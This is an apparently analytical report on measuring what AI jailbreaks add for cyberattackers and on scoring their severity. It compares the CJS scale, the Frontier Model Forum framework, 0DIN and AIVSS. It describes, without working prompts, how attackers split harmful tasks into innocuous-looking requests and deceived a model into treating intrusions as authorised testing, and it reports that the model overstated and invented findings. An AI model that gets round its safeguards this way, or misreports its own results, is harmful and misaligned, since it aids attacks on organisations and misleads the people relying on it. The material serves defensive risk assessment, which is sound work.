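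Older tests were unsuitable because weak models could already answer most of the questions, or models with safeguards didn't refuse them. Brown and colleagues used an AI model to write 4,800 candidate biology questions. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it and weaker open-weight models usually got it wrong. Only 50 met all three conditions, and the researchers also made a set of cybersecurity questions. They calculate uplift as in the four-arm comparison, with the weak model as the attacker's alternative.

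The main results are for the 50 biology questions, which are multiple choice.

| Guarded model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best ordinary jailbreak | Correct when the task was spread over many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

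Spreading the task helped most with GPT-5, which was the best at refusing direct questions and ordinary jailbreaks. The weak model scored close to random guessing, so the uplift was large. Part of that uplift came from the researchers choosing questions that weak models fail. Current open-weight models would probably answer many of them correctly, and choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out an attack.

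The result still matters for measuring what a jailbreak adds. A tester who only asked GPT-5 the questions directly would conclude that attackers can get almost nothing from the guarded model. If a new jailbreak then reached 60%, it would seem to add nearly 59 percentage points, but it would add about 9 points to what a patient attacker could already get from the guarded model.

Brown and colleagues measured detection by how often a detector gives a harmful request a higher danger score than a harmless one. Random guessing would achieve a rate of 0.5, and a perfect detector would achieve 1. An off-the-shelf classifier achieved 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on spread-out requests. Training it on examples of both raised the rates to 0.89 and 0.76.

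The researchers then gave detectors the most suspicious requests from each user's history, so the detectors could judge the user instead of a single message. The small trained classifier's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Results got worse when a smaller share of a user's requests were harmful, because the detectors flagged more innocent people.

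Evaluators need to measure uplift and detection together because a powerful technique may be easy to catch. Suppose one technique lets an attacker complete an extra 50 tasks in every 100, but each task carries a 10% risk of a ban. The attacker attempts 10 tasks on average before losing the account, and gains 5 extra successes. A second technique adds only 25 successes in every 100 tasks, so it would rank lower in a test of the model's answers alone. But if its risk of a ban is 1% per task, the account lasts for 100 tasks on average and the attacker gains 25 extra successes.

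These calculations assume that a ban ends the attack and that the developer can connect all of a person's requests. An attacker with several accounts may appear to be several people, each with a short and innocent history. If the developer deletes records after 30 days, it may also fail to connect the requests of someone who spreads the work over three months.

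## From model output to a successful attack

An attacker with a working exploit and continued access to the account that produced it still needs other things to cause harm, including a target that has both the flaw and something worth taking, servers to attack from, a way to stay unnoticed, and usually a way to turn stolen data into money. If a jailbreak doesn't help with whatever is holding the attacker back, it may add very little harm.

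### The step that holds an attack back

Suppose an extortion gang works in three stages. The numbers in this invented example show how many companies it can handle at each stage in a month.

| Stage | Without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak that writes exploits | With a jailbreak that helps to run negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Stealing data unnoticed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
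| Negotiating and collecting the ransom | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| **Companies extorted** | **4** | **4** | **12** |

The first jailbreak doubles the number of break-ins but adds no victims, because the gang already breaks into more companies than it can extort. The second triples the number of victims rather than quadrupling it, because data theft becomes the bottleneck at 12 companies a month. A tester who measured only the quality of exploits would wrongly rank the first jailbreak above the second.

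Extra break-ins can still do some harm. The gang could pick the four richest companies out of 40 instead of 20, or sell the access it can't use to another gang that needs it. An assessor should therefore identify the bottleneck for everyone who might buy the output, as well as for the person who produced it.

Phishing is a possible real example. Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted a gradual rise in attacks until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, which had given away domain names. ChatGPT had come out only months earlier, so losing free domains seems to have mattered more to phishers than gaining a tool that writes fluently. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make their emails easy to see through, so that only the most gullible people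 reply. Better writing wouldn't help a scammer who works that way.

Attacks can still fail after the code is written. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published an analysis of AI prompts and project files that attackers had accidentally left exposed. One operator used AI to turn public research on a web software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. Its target list had 9,180 entries, and the stolen files came from 54 of them, or 0.6%. Another user's AI assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without getting in. A third user built a bulk-mail platform with AI, but its messages failed authentication throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to restrict them.

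### What different attackers lack

The same output can be useless to one attacker and valuable to another, depending on what each can already do.

| Attacker | What is usually missing | What the attacker could use instead | Where a jailbreak could add most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | The skill to choose targets, repair a failed exploit, stay hidden and get paid | Free scanners, ready-made tools, an open-weight model | Doing the whole attack |
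| Criminal group | Staff time, and sometimes specialists | Stolen passwords, bought access, hired experts, an open-weight model on rented servers | Handling more victims at once |
| State service | Enough experts for every target, and flaws that nobody else knows | Its own experts, saved flaws, privately run models | Difficult research and more operations at once |

A state service that only wants information also doesn't need to collect a ransom, so the last stage of the gang's work doesn't limit it.

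An expert often gains more than a novice from an incomplete output. Suppose a jailbroken model finds an input that crashes a program. An expert who would have needed three weeks to find that input and another week to turn it into an exploit saves three-quarters of the work, while a novice who can't write the exploit gains nothing.

The reverse can happen when the model carries out the whole attack. If it raises a novice's success rate from 0% to 30% and an expert's from 80% to 90%, the novice gains three times as much per attempt. There are also far more novices than experts. But the expert may gain more overall by running many copies of the model against better-chosen targets.

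The evidence on skill is mixed. Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Unskilled attackers made tools that worked but did little, and they struggled to improve them, while skilled attackers built sophisticated systems. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found a weaker link with skill among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 for its threat profile, the model's contribution and the harm the account did or could have done. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it explained about 8% of the variation.

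These findings are less contradictory than they look, because Talos judged what people managed to build, while Guru and colleagues scored how worrying each case was. Their score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a beginner who asks the model to do everything may score high and still fail. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 accounts may not be typical.

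Their data does show which parts of an attack people use a model for. About 69% of the accounts used it to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise. A jailbreak that only gets a model to write malware therefore adds to help many attackers already get from AI, while one that lets the model work reliably inside a live network would help with something few of them have used AI for.

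### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a model working inside live networks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" without giving a number. Over ten days, it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned victims.

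The operators chose the targets and deceived the model into treating the work as authorised defensive testing. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The model mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the move from searching to exploiting, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

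Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but a share of the labour is not a measure of uplift. If an intrusion takes 100 hours of work and the model does 85 of them, a group with a fixed staff could attack almost seven times as many targets (100 / 15), but only if staff time was what limited the number of attacks. The gain would be smaller if the group was short of worthwhile targets or of analysts to read what it stole. A well-resourced state group could also have done the same work more slowly with its own people.

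The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, but Anthropic doesn't say how much time this took. The company considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account. The report names no victims and lists no network addresses or malicious files that other defenders could search for, which some security researchers criticised when it came out. Anthropic based the 80% to 90% estimate on the pace, number and pattern of the requests, but doesn't show the calculation. It also describes the attack as largely free of human intervention, although people made the main decisions. Anthropic sells the model and recommends it for defence in the same report,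 so it had a reason to make both the attack and the model look impressive. But Anthropic also admits that attackers got past its safeguards and broke into real organisations, which a company has little reason to invent.

The group relied overwhelmingly on free, standard hacking tools, which a sceptic could cite as another reason to doubt that the model gave it much uplift. Anthropic accepts the fact but concludes that attackers no longer need new techniques if a model can coordinate ordinary ones. Without the bypass, the group would still have had those tools and its own software for directing the model, to which it could presumably have connected a different one. Open-weight models were then further behind in cybersecurity than they are now, so the substitute would probably have made more mistakes. The bypass therefore probably let the group attack more organisations at once, but the published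 evidence doesn't show that any single intrusion depended on it.

### Misuse in 2026

Talos found one case in which the attacker did switch models. A Spanish-speaking actor wanted to find flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, and the actor spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before moving to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The actor's AI agent copied one application's database, with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. The safeguard delayed the attack but didn't prevent it, so a jailbreak of the first model would have saved the attacker time and added little else.

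In another case, someone with little understanding of programming used a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic. The model's safeguards took effect only after it had delivered the basic tool, though they then slowed further work. The person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs that could send the traffic. The model supplied the missing programming skill, but its output would have been much less useful to someone without the TVs.

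The low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies shows how far a novice can get without understanding each step. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that he had copied his Claude installation from a developer's hacked server. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that vague prompts were often enough, because Claude researched the exposed services and wrote the exploits. Claude also ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay. But it didn't make him good at hiding. According to Uren, he edited his CV on a hacked server, and the researchers learned his full name and location from it. Uren and OALABS's editor both think a less restricted model could probably have done the same work, but nobody tested this by repeating the attacks with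 one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and includes addresses and other traces that defenders can look for in several of them. Three cases involve very different attackers:

- **A lone hacktivist** targeted 42 political and related organisations in Europe and got into at least 14. He ran the campaign for a month on stolen keys, the codes that programs use to access a paid AI service, so his requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners.
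- **Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters**, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.
- **A Russian espionage group** used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

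Anthropic believes that about a year earlier, each of these campaigns would have needed a team of skilled people. It is comparing the attackers with people who have no AI, not with people who use an open-weight model. The company also warns against judging harm by how little the humans did, because people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

A fourth case suggests that at least one attacker wanted more than the models already available. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This effort would make little sense if open-weight models were a full substitute, though the criminal may have hoped to sell the access or may have overestimated the new model.

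Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models during the nine-month period. Safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months, and Mythos was available only to selected organisations. Attackers who were succeeding with older models also had less reason to try the newer ones. Nobody has yet been caught using a jailbreak of the strongest models in an attack, so the documented cases provide little evidence about what such a jailbreak would add.

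They are also weak evidence of which models attackers prefer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports Talos research finding that hackers of all skill levels mostly use closed models. However, the researchers worked from logs left by programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which normally use closed models. Anthropic sees only Claude users. A careful attacker with a private open-weight model would appear in neither collection.

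### The case against relying on cyber evaluations

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in early 2025 that tests of a model's hacking skill are not enough to assess harm. A risk assessment has to identify a danger and estimate how often it will occur and how bad the results will be. A benchmark identifies the danger but provides only part of the estimate of how often it will occur. How often attackers use a tool also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more people at once, takes little skill to use and helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts the tool and whether it allows new kinds of attack or brings in new attackers.

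Lukošiūtė and Swanda feared that research on AI hacking might follow the pattern of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a recognition system misreads them. Researchers had written thousands of papers on these over a decade, but there were no documented cases of criminals using the mathematical techniques to cause real harm.

That comparison no longer holds, because attackers have now used AI to break into real organisations many times. Several of the judgements behind their "moderate" rating are also out of date, because they were about people asking a chatbot questions, while most of the recent cases involve agents that act on their own.

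| Judgement about chatbots in 2025 | Evidence about agents since then |
|---|---|
| No dramatic increase in scale | ShinyHunters affiliates took login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in 34 hours |
| Complete novices can't carry out a whole attack | A low-skilled hacker broke into at least 14 companies |
| No change in the ability to avoid detection | A Russian group automatically rebuilt malware that security products had caught |
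| No new kinds of attack | Anthropic says the attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and phishing |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would worry more if an open-weight model without safety training became much more accurate, or if free tools automated the work that follows a break-in. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic reports that two of the groups in its 2026 cases used publicly available attack software such as PentAGI. This software gives anyone much of the structure that GTG-1002 had to build.

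Their main argument still applies to the strongest models. When GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest range, it didn't have to evade a security team or sell anything afterwards, so an assessor still has to estimate those parts of an attack separately.

Capability tests can also underestimate the danger. GTG-1002 ran its campaign about seven months before any model completed AISI's 32-step range unaided. A model that gets stuck halfway through a test may still be very useful to people who choose its targets, check its claims and take over when it fails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the objection that broad testing gives early warning of threats that a risk assessment would miss. But in this case, a warning that depended on a model finishing the range alone would have come after the attack.

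### Trials with human attackers

Records of real attacks don't show what the attackers would have done without the model. Researchers can test this directly with a controlled trial, randomly assigning people to attack a test system with or without AI. Such trials are rare in cybersecurity. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention that some benchmark suites have included human trials in hacking contests, but those trials predate the agents of 2026.

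*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a researcher with a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience used an AI hacking framework on five contest challenges and solved four. Three of the four contestants used for comparison also failed to solve the fifth. This suggests that AI can help a technically trained beginner keep up with contestants. But the researcher was the only beginner tested, and no similar beginner tried the challenges without AI.

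In a larger study of defenders, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people looked for phishing emails and 24 looked for network intrusions. With a model's help, the phishing group raised fewer false alarms and the intrusion group missed fewer attacks. Recognising an attack is a different skill from carrying one out, so the study doesn't measure how much AI helps an attacker.

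Trials are worth running because a model's high test scores may not translate into practical help. In a biology trial, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to do laboratory work with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The models had scored well on biology tests, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many novices completed the whole procedure.

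A second biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), has a useful design. It compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI and models working alone on computer-based tasks. The models-only group matters for hacking because an agent may do worse with a novice supervising it than it would alone. To measure what a jailbreak adds, a cyber trial would also need a group using the best open-weight model.

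The trial would also need many people. If 5% of novices succeeded with the open-weight model and 10% with the jailbroken one, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. If the jailbreak raised the rate to 20%, about 70 per group would be enough. Even a trial of that size would probably end once participants got into the test network or copied a file, because researchers can't easily simulate collecting a ransom or avoiding the police for months.

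## Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A developer that learns of a jailbreak has to respond within hours or days, long before anyone could run a trial with hundreds of novices. It needs a rough way to decide whether the jailbreak calls for a routine fix or for switching the model off. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for this purpose, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic hoped that a shared standard would help developers sort new findings and describe their risks to governments consistently.

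### The four axes

An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could lead to real attacks.

| Axis | What the assessor judges | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful use takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No further at all | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
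| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

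Capability gain, another name for uplift, concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that produces exploits that would impress an expert, but only after elaborate prompting, scores high on capability gain and low on ease. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes ease as whether someone could automate the jailbreak and build it into an application for others to use.

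Attackers can gain from a jailbreak even if they could have reached the same result without it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) also counts a large saving in expertise, time or resources as a gain. Mitchell also describes a middle level of discoverability for techniques that testers would find with ordinary effort.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (None, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were five times as serious, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

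If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the level given by the sum but never lower it. The assessor might raise it because of a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer cannot quickly fix the jailbreak, or because an attacker could combine it with other unfixed ones to do much more harm.

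### Two cases, scored step by step

In its examples, Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks. At the other extreme, it gives CJS-0 to a jailbreak that produces a harmless example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) like those in common tutorials.

The next table gives illustrative scores for that public prompt and the Amazon finding, assuming that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and that the levels above zero divide the 16 points evenly. A total of 1–4 is therefore Low, 5–8 Medium, 9–12 High and 13–16 Critical.

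| | Public prompt | Amazon finding, on Anthropic's reading | Amazon finding, small gain | Amazon finding, large gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Breadth | 4 | Not scored | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | Not scored | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 4 | Not scored | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Level | CJS-4 | CJS-0 | CJS-2 | CJS-3 |

The public prompt gets 4 for capability gain if the underlying model can do expert work that no other tool can. It gets 4 for breadth because it works on many tasks, 4 for ease because one prompt is enough, and 4 for discoverability because anyone can copy it.

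Anthropic's comparison with other models implies a capability gain of zero for the Amazon finding, because they could all produce the same exploit demonstration. With no capability gain, the assessor has nothing further to score.

A critic could argue from the exploit demonstration that the same rewording would also work on harder software. Breadth gets 1, because the technique worked on more than one flaw but only for reviewing and repairing code. Ease gets 2, because the request took no prompting skill but the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards. Discoverability gets 4, because any programmer might ask a model to fix some code. These scores add up to 7, and a capability gain of 1 brings the total to 8, which is Medium. If the technique made Fable 5 find flaws that other models miss, capability gain would be 3 and the total would be 10, which is High.

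Two raters who agree on the other three scores can still rate the same jailbreak CJS-0 and CJS-3 if they disagree about capability gain, as the two sides did in June. The scale would not have settled that disagreement, but using it would have made clear that they needed to run a comparison on difficult flaws.

If the public prompt had a capability gain of 1, its total would be 13, which is still Critical on these assumed bands. If the gain were zero, it would be rated CJS-0. A tester who can't decide whether a jailbreak saves an expert a little time or none would therefore be choosing between the top and bottom of the scale. Different cut-offs could make this jump smaller, but the other three axes would still add 12 points as soon as the gain rose above zero.

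### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023. Kumari's *Explained* says the framework is meant to provide a common way to measure how serious a bypass of cyber safeguards is and to identify which weaknesses need attention. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

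The Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Adding severity and likelihood gives a final rating from low to critical.

A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. For ease of deployment, a jailbreak scores 0 if an expert must constantly steer it and 3 if it lets a novice start an automated attack. For ease of discovery, it scores 0 if finding it takes special access, costly infrastructure or a lot of compute.

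Capability gain has more weight than in Anthropic's draft because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. If the ceiling prevents a small gain from producing a high final rating, it removes the jump from None to Critical. The Amazon finding with a gain of 1 would then stay near the bottom of the scale, even though anyone could have found the technique by chance.

A capability gain of zero means the jailbreak is no better than existing models or tools. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that floods a website with traffic. Criminals can already hire someone to do that, so the jailbreak scores zero unless it produces a better attack than they could buy. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still do harm. The developer should deal with it through its usage policies and the ordinary ratings for security flaws.

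The other end of the axis is harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak scores 3 if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. This measures how much capability the model retains, which can be high even when the jailbreak gives attackers no uplift. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol would score 3 on CyberGym by this definition, but it would score 0 if the open-weight GLM-5.3 is as good at those tasks as Z.ai reports, because attackers would gain nothing over an existing tool. An assessor should first compare the model with existing tools, then use retained capability only to judge how much of the model's advantage over them the jailbreak releases.

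### Adding unlike things

Adding up scores on Anthropic's axes can give the same total to two jailbreaks that differ greatly in potential harm. Suppose a trusted researcher has found a jailbreak that gives expert-level help with every kind of attack, and has told only the developer. It would be a disaster if it leaked, and it might score 4 for gain, 4 for breadth, 2 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 10. A trick that thousands of people know, and that saves beginners a few minutes on several tasks, will probably never be more than a nuisance, but it could also total 10, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the same axes.

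If the scores are added, a widely known jailbreak can get a high severity rating even if it doesn't help attackers. The formula for extra harm instead multiplies the share of attackers who have the jailbreak by what each of them gains from it, so if either is zero, the extra harm is zero.

There is a good reason to add the points together. Anthropic describes its levels as "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. If one point on any axis meant three times as much expected harm, two jailbreaks with 10 points each would be equally serious, whichever axes the points came from. This would also explain why zero capability gain needs its own rule, since zero has no logarithm and no number of points could represent a jailbreak that adds nothing.

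The defence works only if a point is worth the same on every axis. If each point triples the harm, moving from 0 to 4 on discoverability would multiply it by 81. But tens of thousands of people might copy a public jailbreak, whereas only one trusted researcher knows the secret one. An accurate logarithmic scale would give discoverability more points or make each of its points worth more. Nobody seems to have checked the weights against data on real attacks, and there may be too few documented cases to do so.

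Until someone does, developers should publish the four scores along with the level, because the two jailbreaks with 10 points need different responses. The developer should fix the secret one urgently and keep it quiet, but can leave the well-known trick for the next routine update.

Summing also gives an assessor no way to record "unknown", so they have to enter a number for capability gain even if nobody has tried the jailbreak on difficult software. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level gives some protection because it stops a developer from using vague judgement to reduce a high total, but it doesn't help if the developer enters zero at the start.

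### When the score falls by itself

A jailbreak of a closed model could drop from CJS-4 to CJS-0 within days if another company released an equally capable open-weight model. The jailbroken model would be unchanged, and attackers as a group would be more dangerous than before. Anthropic's Log4Shell examples show the same drop over a longer period. The Forum's baseline also changes over time, so a score of zero in 2026 won't mean the same as a score of zero in 2028.

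The lower score is right for deciding how urgently to fix the jailbreak, but a run of falling scores would not mean the world is getting safer.

The definition of "existing tools" therefore deserves as much attention as the axes. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from harmonizing their practices.

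A rating would be more useful if it included its date and the models used for comparison, for example "CJS-0 on June 30, 2026, compared with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7". Another assessor could then repeat the comparison when a rival model becomes unavailable or gets better safeguards. A second score against a fixed baseline would show how far total capability had risen.

### Tools, agents and deployment

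Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that Anthropic's four axes leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak might make a customer-service chatbot say something embarrassing, or make an agent with access to a company's live systems delete the company's data. The article recommends that future versions of the axes cover which systems and data the model can reach and what it can do without approval.

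These dangers are partly different. A criminal who jailbreaks Fable 5 from a private account supplies the tools and chooses the victim, while one who manipulates a company's AI agent uses the access that the company gave the agent. Anthropic designed its scale for the first danger. A general rating can't cover the second, because every company connects its agents to different systems. Each company would have to adjust the score for its own agents, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never did so for ordinary software flaws.

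Long tasks matter for both dangers, but neither scale has an axis for them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS shortly before Anthropic's draft, proposes an axis called depth. It distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for a single question, those that last through a conversation, and those that hold up while an agent works on its own. CNAS notes that Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 describes such a progression. AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend it to agent tasks.

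An assessor could include depth under capability gain, since an attacker who loses the model's help after one answer gains less. But depth is harder to overlook if it has its own score, and the losses that Zhu and colleagues measured in jailbroken agents suggest that depth can change the result considerably.

### What security teams learned from CVSS

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Software makers, security teams and regulators have used CVSS for nearly two decades to describe severity in the same terms. Many organisations also used it to decide which flaws to fix first, but it was much less useful for that.

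A flaw can be rated severe even if no attacker exploits it or the only affected machine isn't connected to a network. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that prioritizing flaws by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. Security teams have since added other systems that each cover something CVSS misses.

| System | What a security team gets from it | What it misses | Closest equivalent for jailbreaks |
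|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10 | Whether anyone exploits the flaw, and how important the affected machine is | The CJS scale and the Forum's framework |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The probability that attackers will exploit a known flaw in the next 30 days | How important the affected machine is | None yet |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) | A list of flaws that attackers have definitely exploited | Exploitation that nobody has confirmed | Developers' occasional reports on misuse |
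| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | A decision about how to respond, reached through a series of questions | Answers to some of the questions, because the data is incomplete | CNAS's proposal to match the response to the risk |

EPSS uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw, along with data from companies that watch for attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, it can give an organisation the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. In directive BOD 26-04, the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC.

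Jailbreak assessors can't simply copy EPSS. Many organisations can see attacks on known software flaws in their network traffic, but usually only the model's developer can see an attacker's prompts. There are also few confirmed cases to learn from. A prediction system would need developers to share records of attempted and successful jailbreaks, including embarrassing ones.

A decision tree needs less data, because one of its branches can be "nobody knows". A developer could first ask whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. If they are, it blocks the technique and searches its logs at once. If not, it asks whether the jailbreak beats the attackers' best alternative. If it doesn't, the fix is routine; if it does, the fix is urgent; and if nobody knows, the developer restricts access for a few days while testers find out. On June 12, the Amazon finding belonged on the "nobody knows"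 branch. By June 30, Anthropic's comparison had moved it to the routine branch for easy flaws, but it stayed on the "nobody knows" branch for hard ones.

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is developing a broader alternative, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which was at version 0.8 in mid-2026. AIVSS covers weaknesses in AI systems generally, including poisoned training data, manipulated models and agents that act against their users' wishes. It focuses first on the risks of agents, and its developers have combined its numerical scores with SSVC's decision trees.

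AIVSS is therefore better suited than the CJS scale to a company that wants to know how much damage an attack on its own AI agent could do. It's less suited to deciding whether a bypass of Fable 5 helps criminals attack others, because that depends on a comparison with other tools, which is central to Anthropic's scale. The two systems could be used together, with AIVSS covering the deployment, which the CJS scale leaves out.

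The company 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, has a further alternative that shows what happens without that comparison. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score runs from 0 to 10:

**Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)**

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The first two measure how many companies and models the jailbreak affects, the third measures how many subjects it works on, and the last measures how accurate and useful the answers are. A jailbreak that works everywhere and gives perfect answers scores 10, even if anyone could find the same answers in a public library. One that works everywhere but produces nonsense still scores 7, though 0DIN wouldn't pay for it, because 0DIN requires the answers to score at least 70% on its tests.

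Unlike Anthropic and the Forum, 0DIN considers whether a technique works across different companies' models. If it does, each company has to fix its own models, and an attacker blocked by one company can move to another. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* is also modeled on CVSS, and it stays closer to CVSS than the other two because it rates the weakness without considering the attacker's alternatives.

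### Who should do the scoring

The developer has the logs, the model without safeguards, and staff who can act on a result the same night, but it also loses money if it rates a jailbreak of its own product as critical. In June, Anthropic would have been rating the finding that led to its best models coming off the market, on a scale whose most important axis it had just defined. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accuses the company of trying to write rules for the whole industry, but agrees that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most.

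Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to the way some software makers score their own flaws. It would prefer to have an established industry organisation, such as OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI, run the scale. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project and so has a stake in who runs the scale. Moving it to OWASP would still leave developers with some influence, because the project's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

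CNAS wants the US government to assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, and test them on other companies' models. They would then rate severity on four axes: universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the released content is, with less weight for capabilities that are already available) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depending on the severity, the government's response would range from asking for a fix to cutting off public access.

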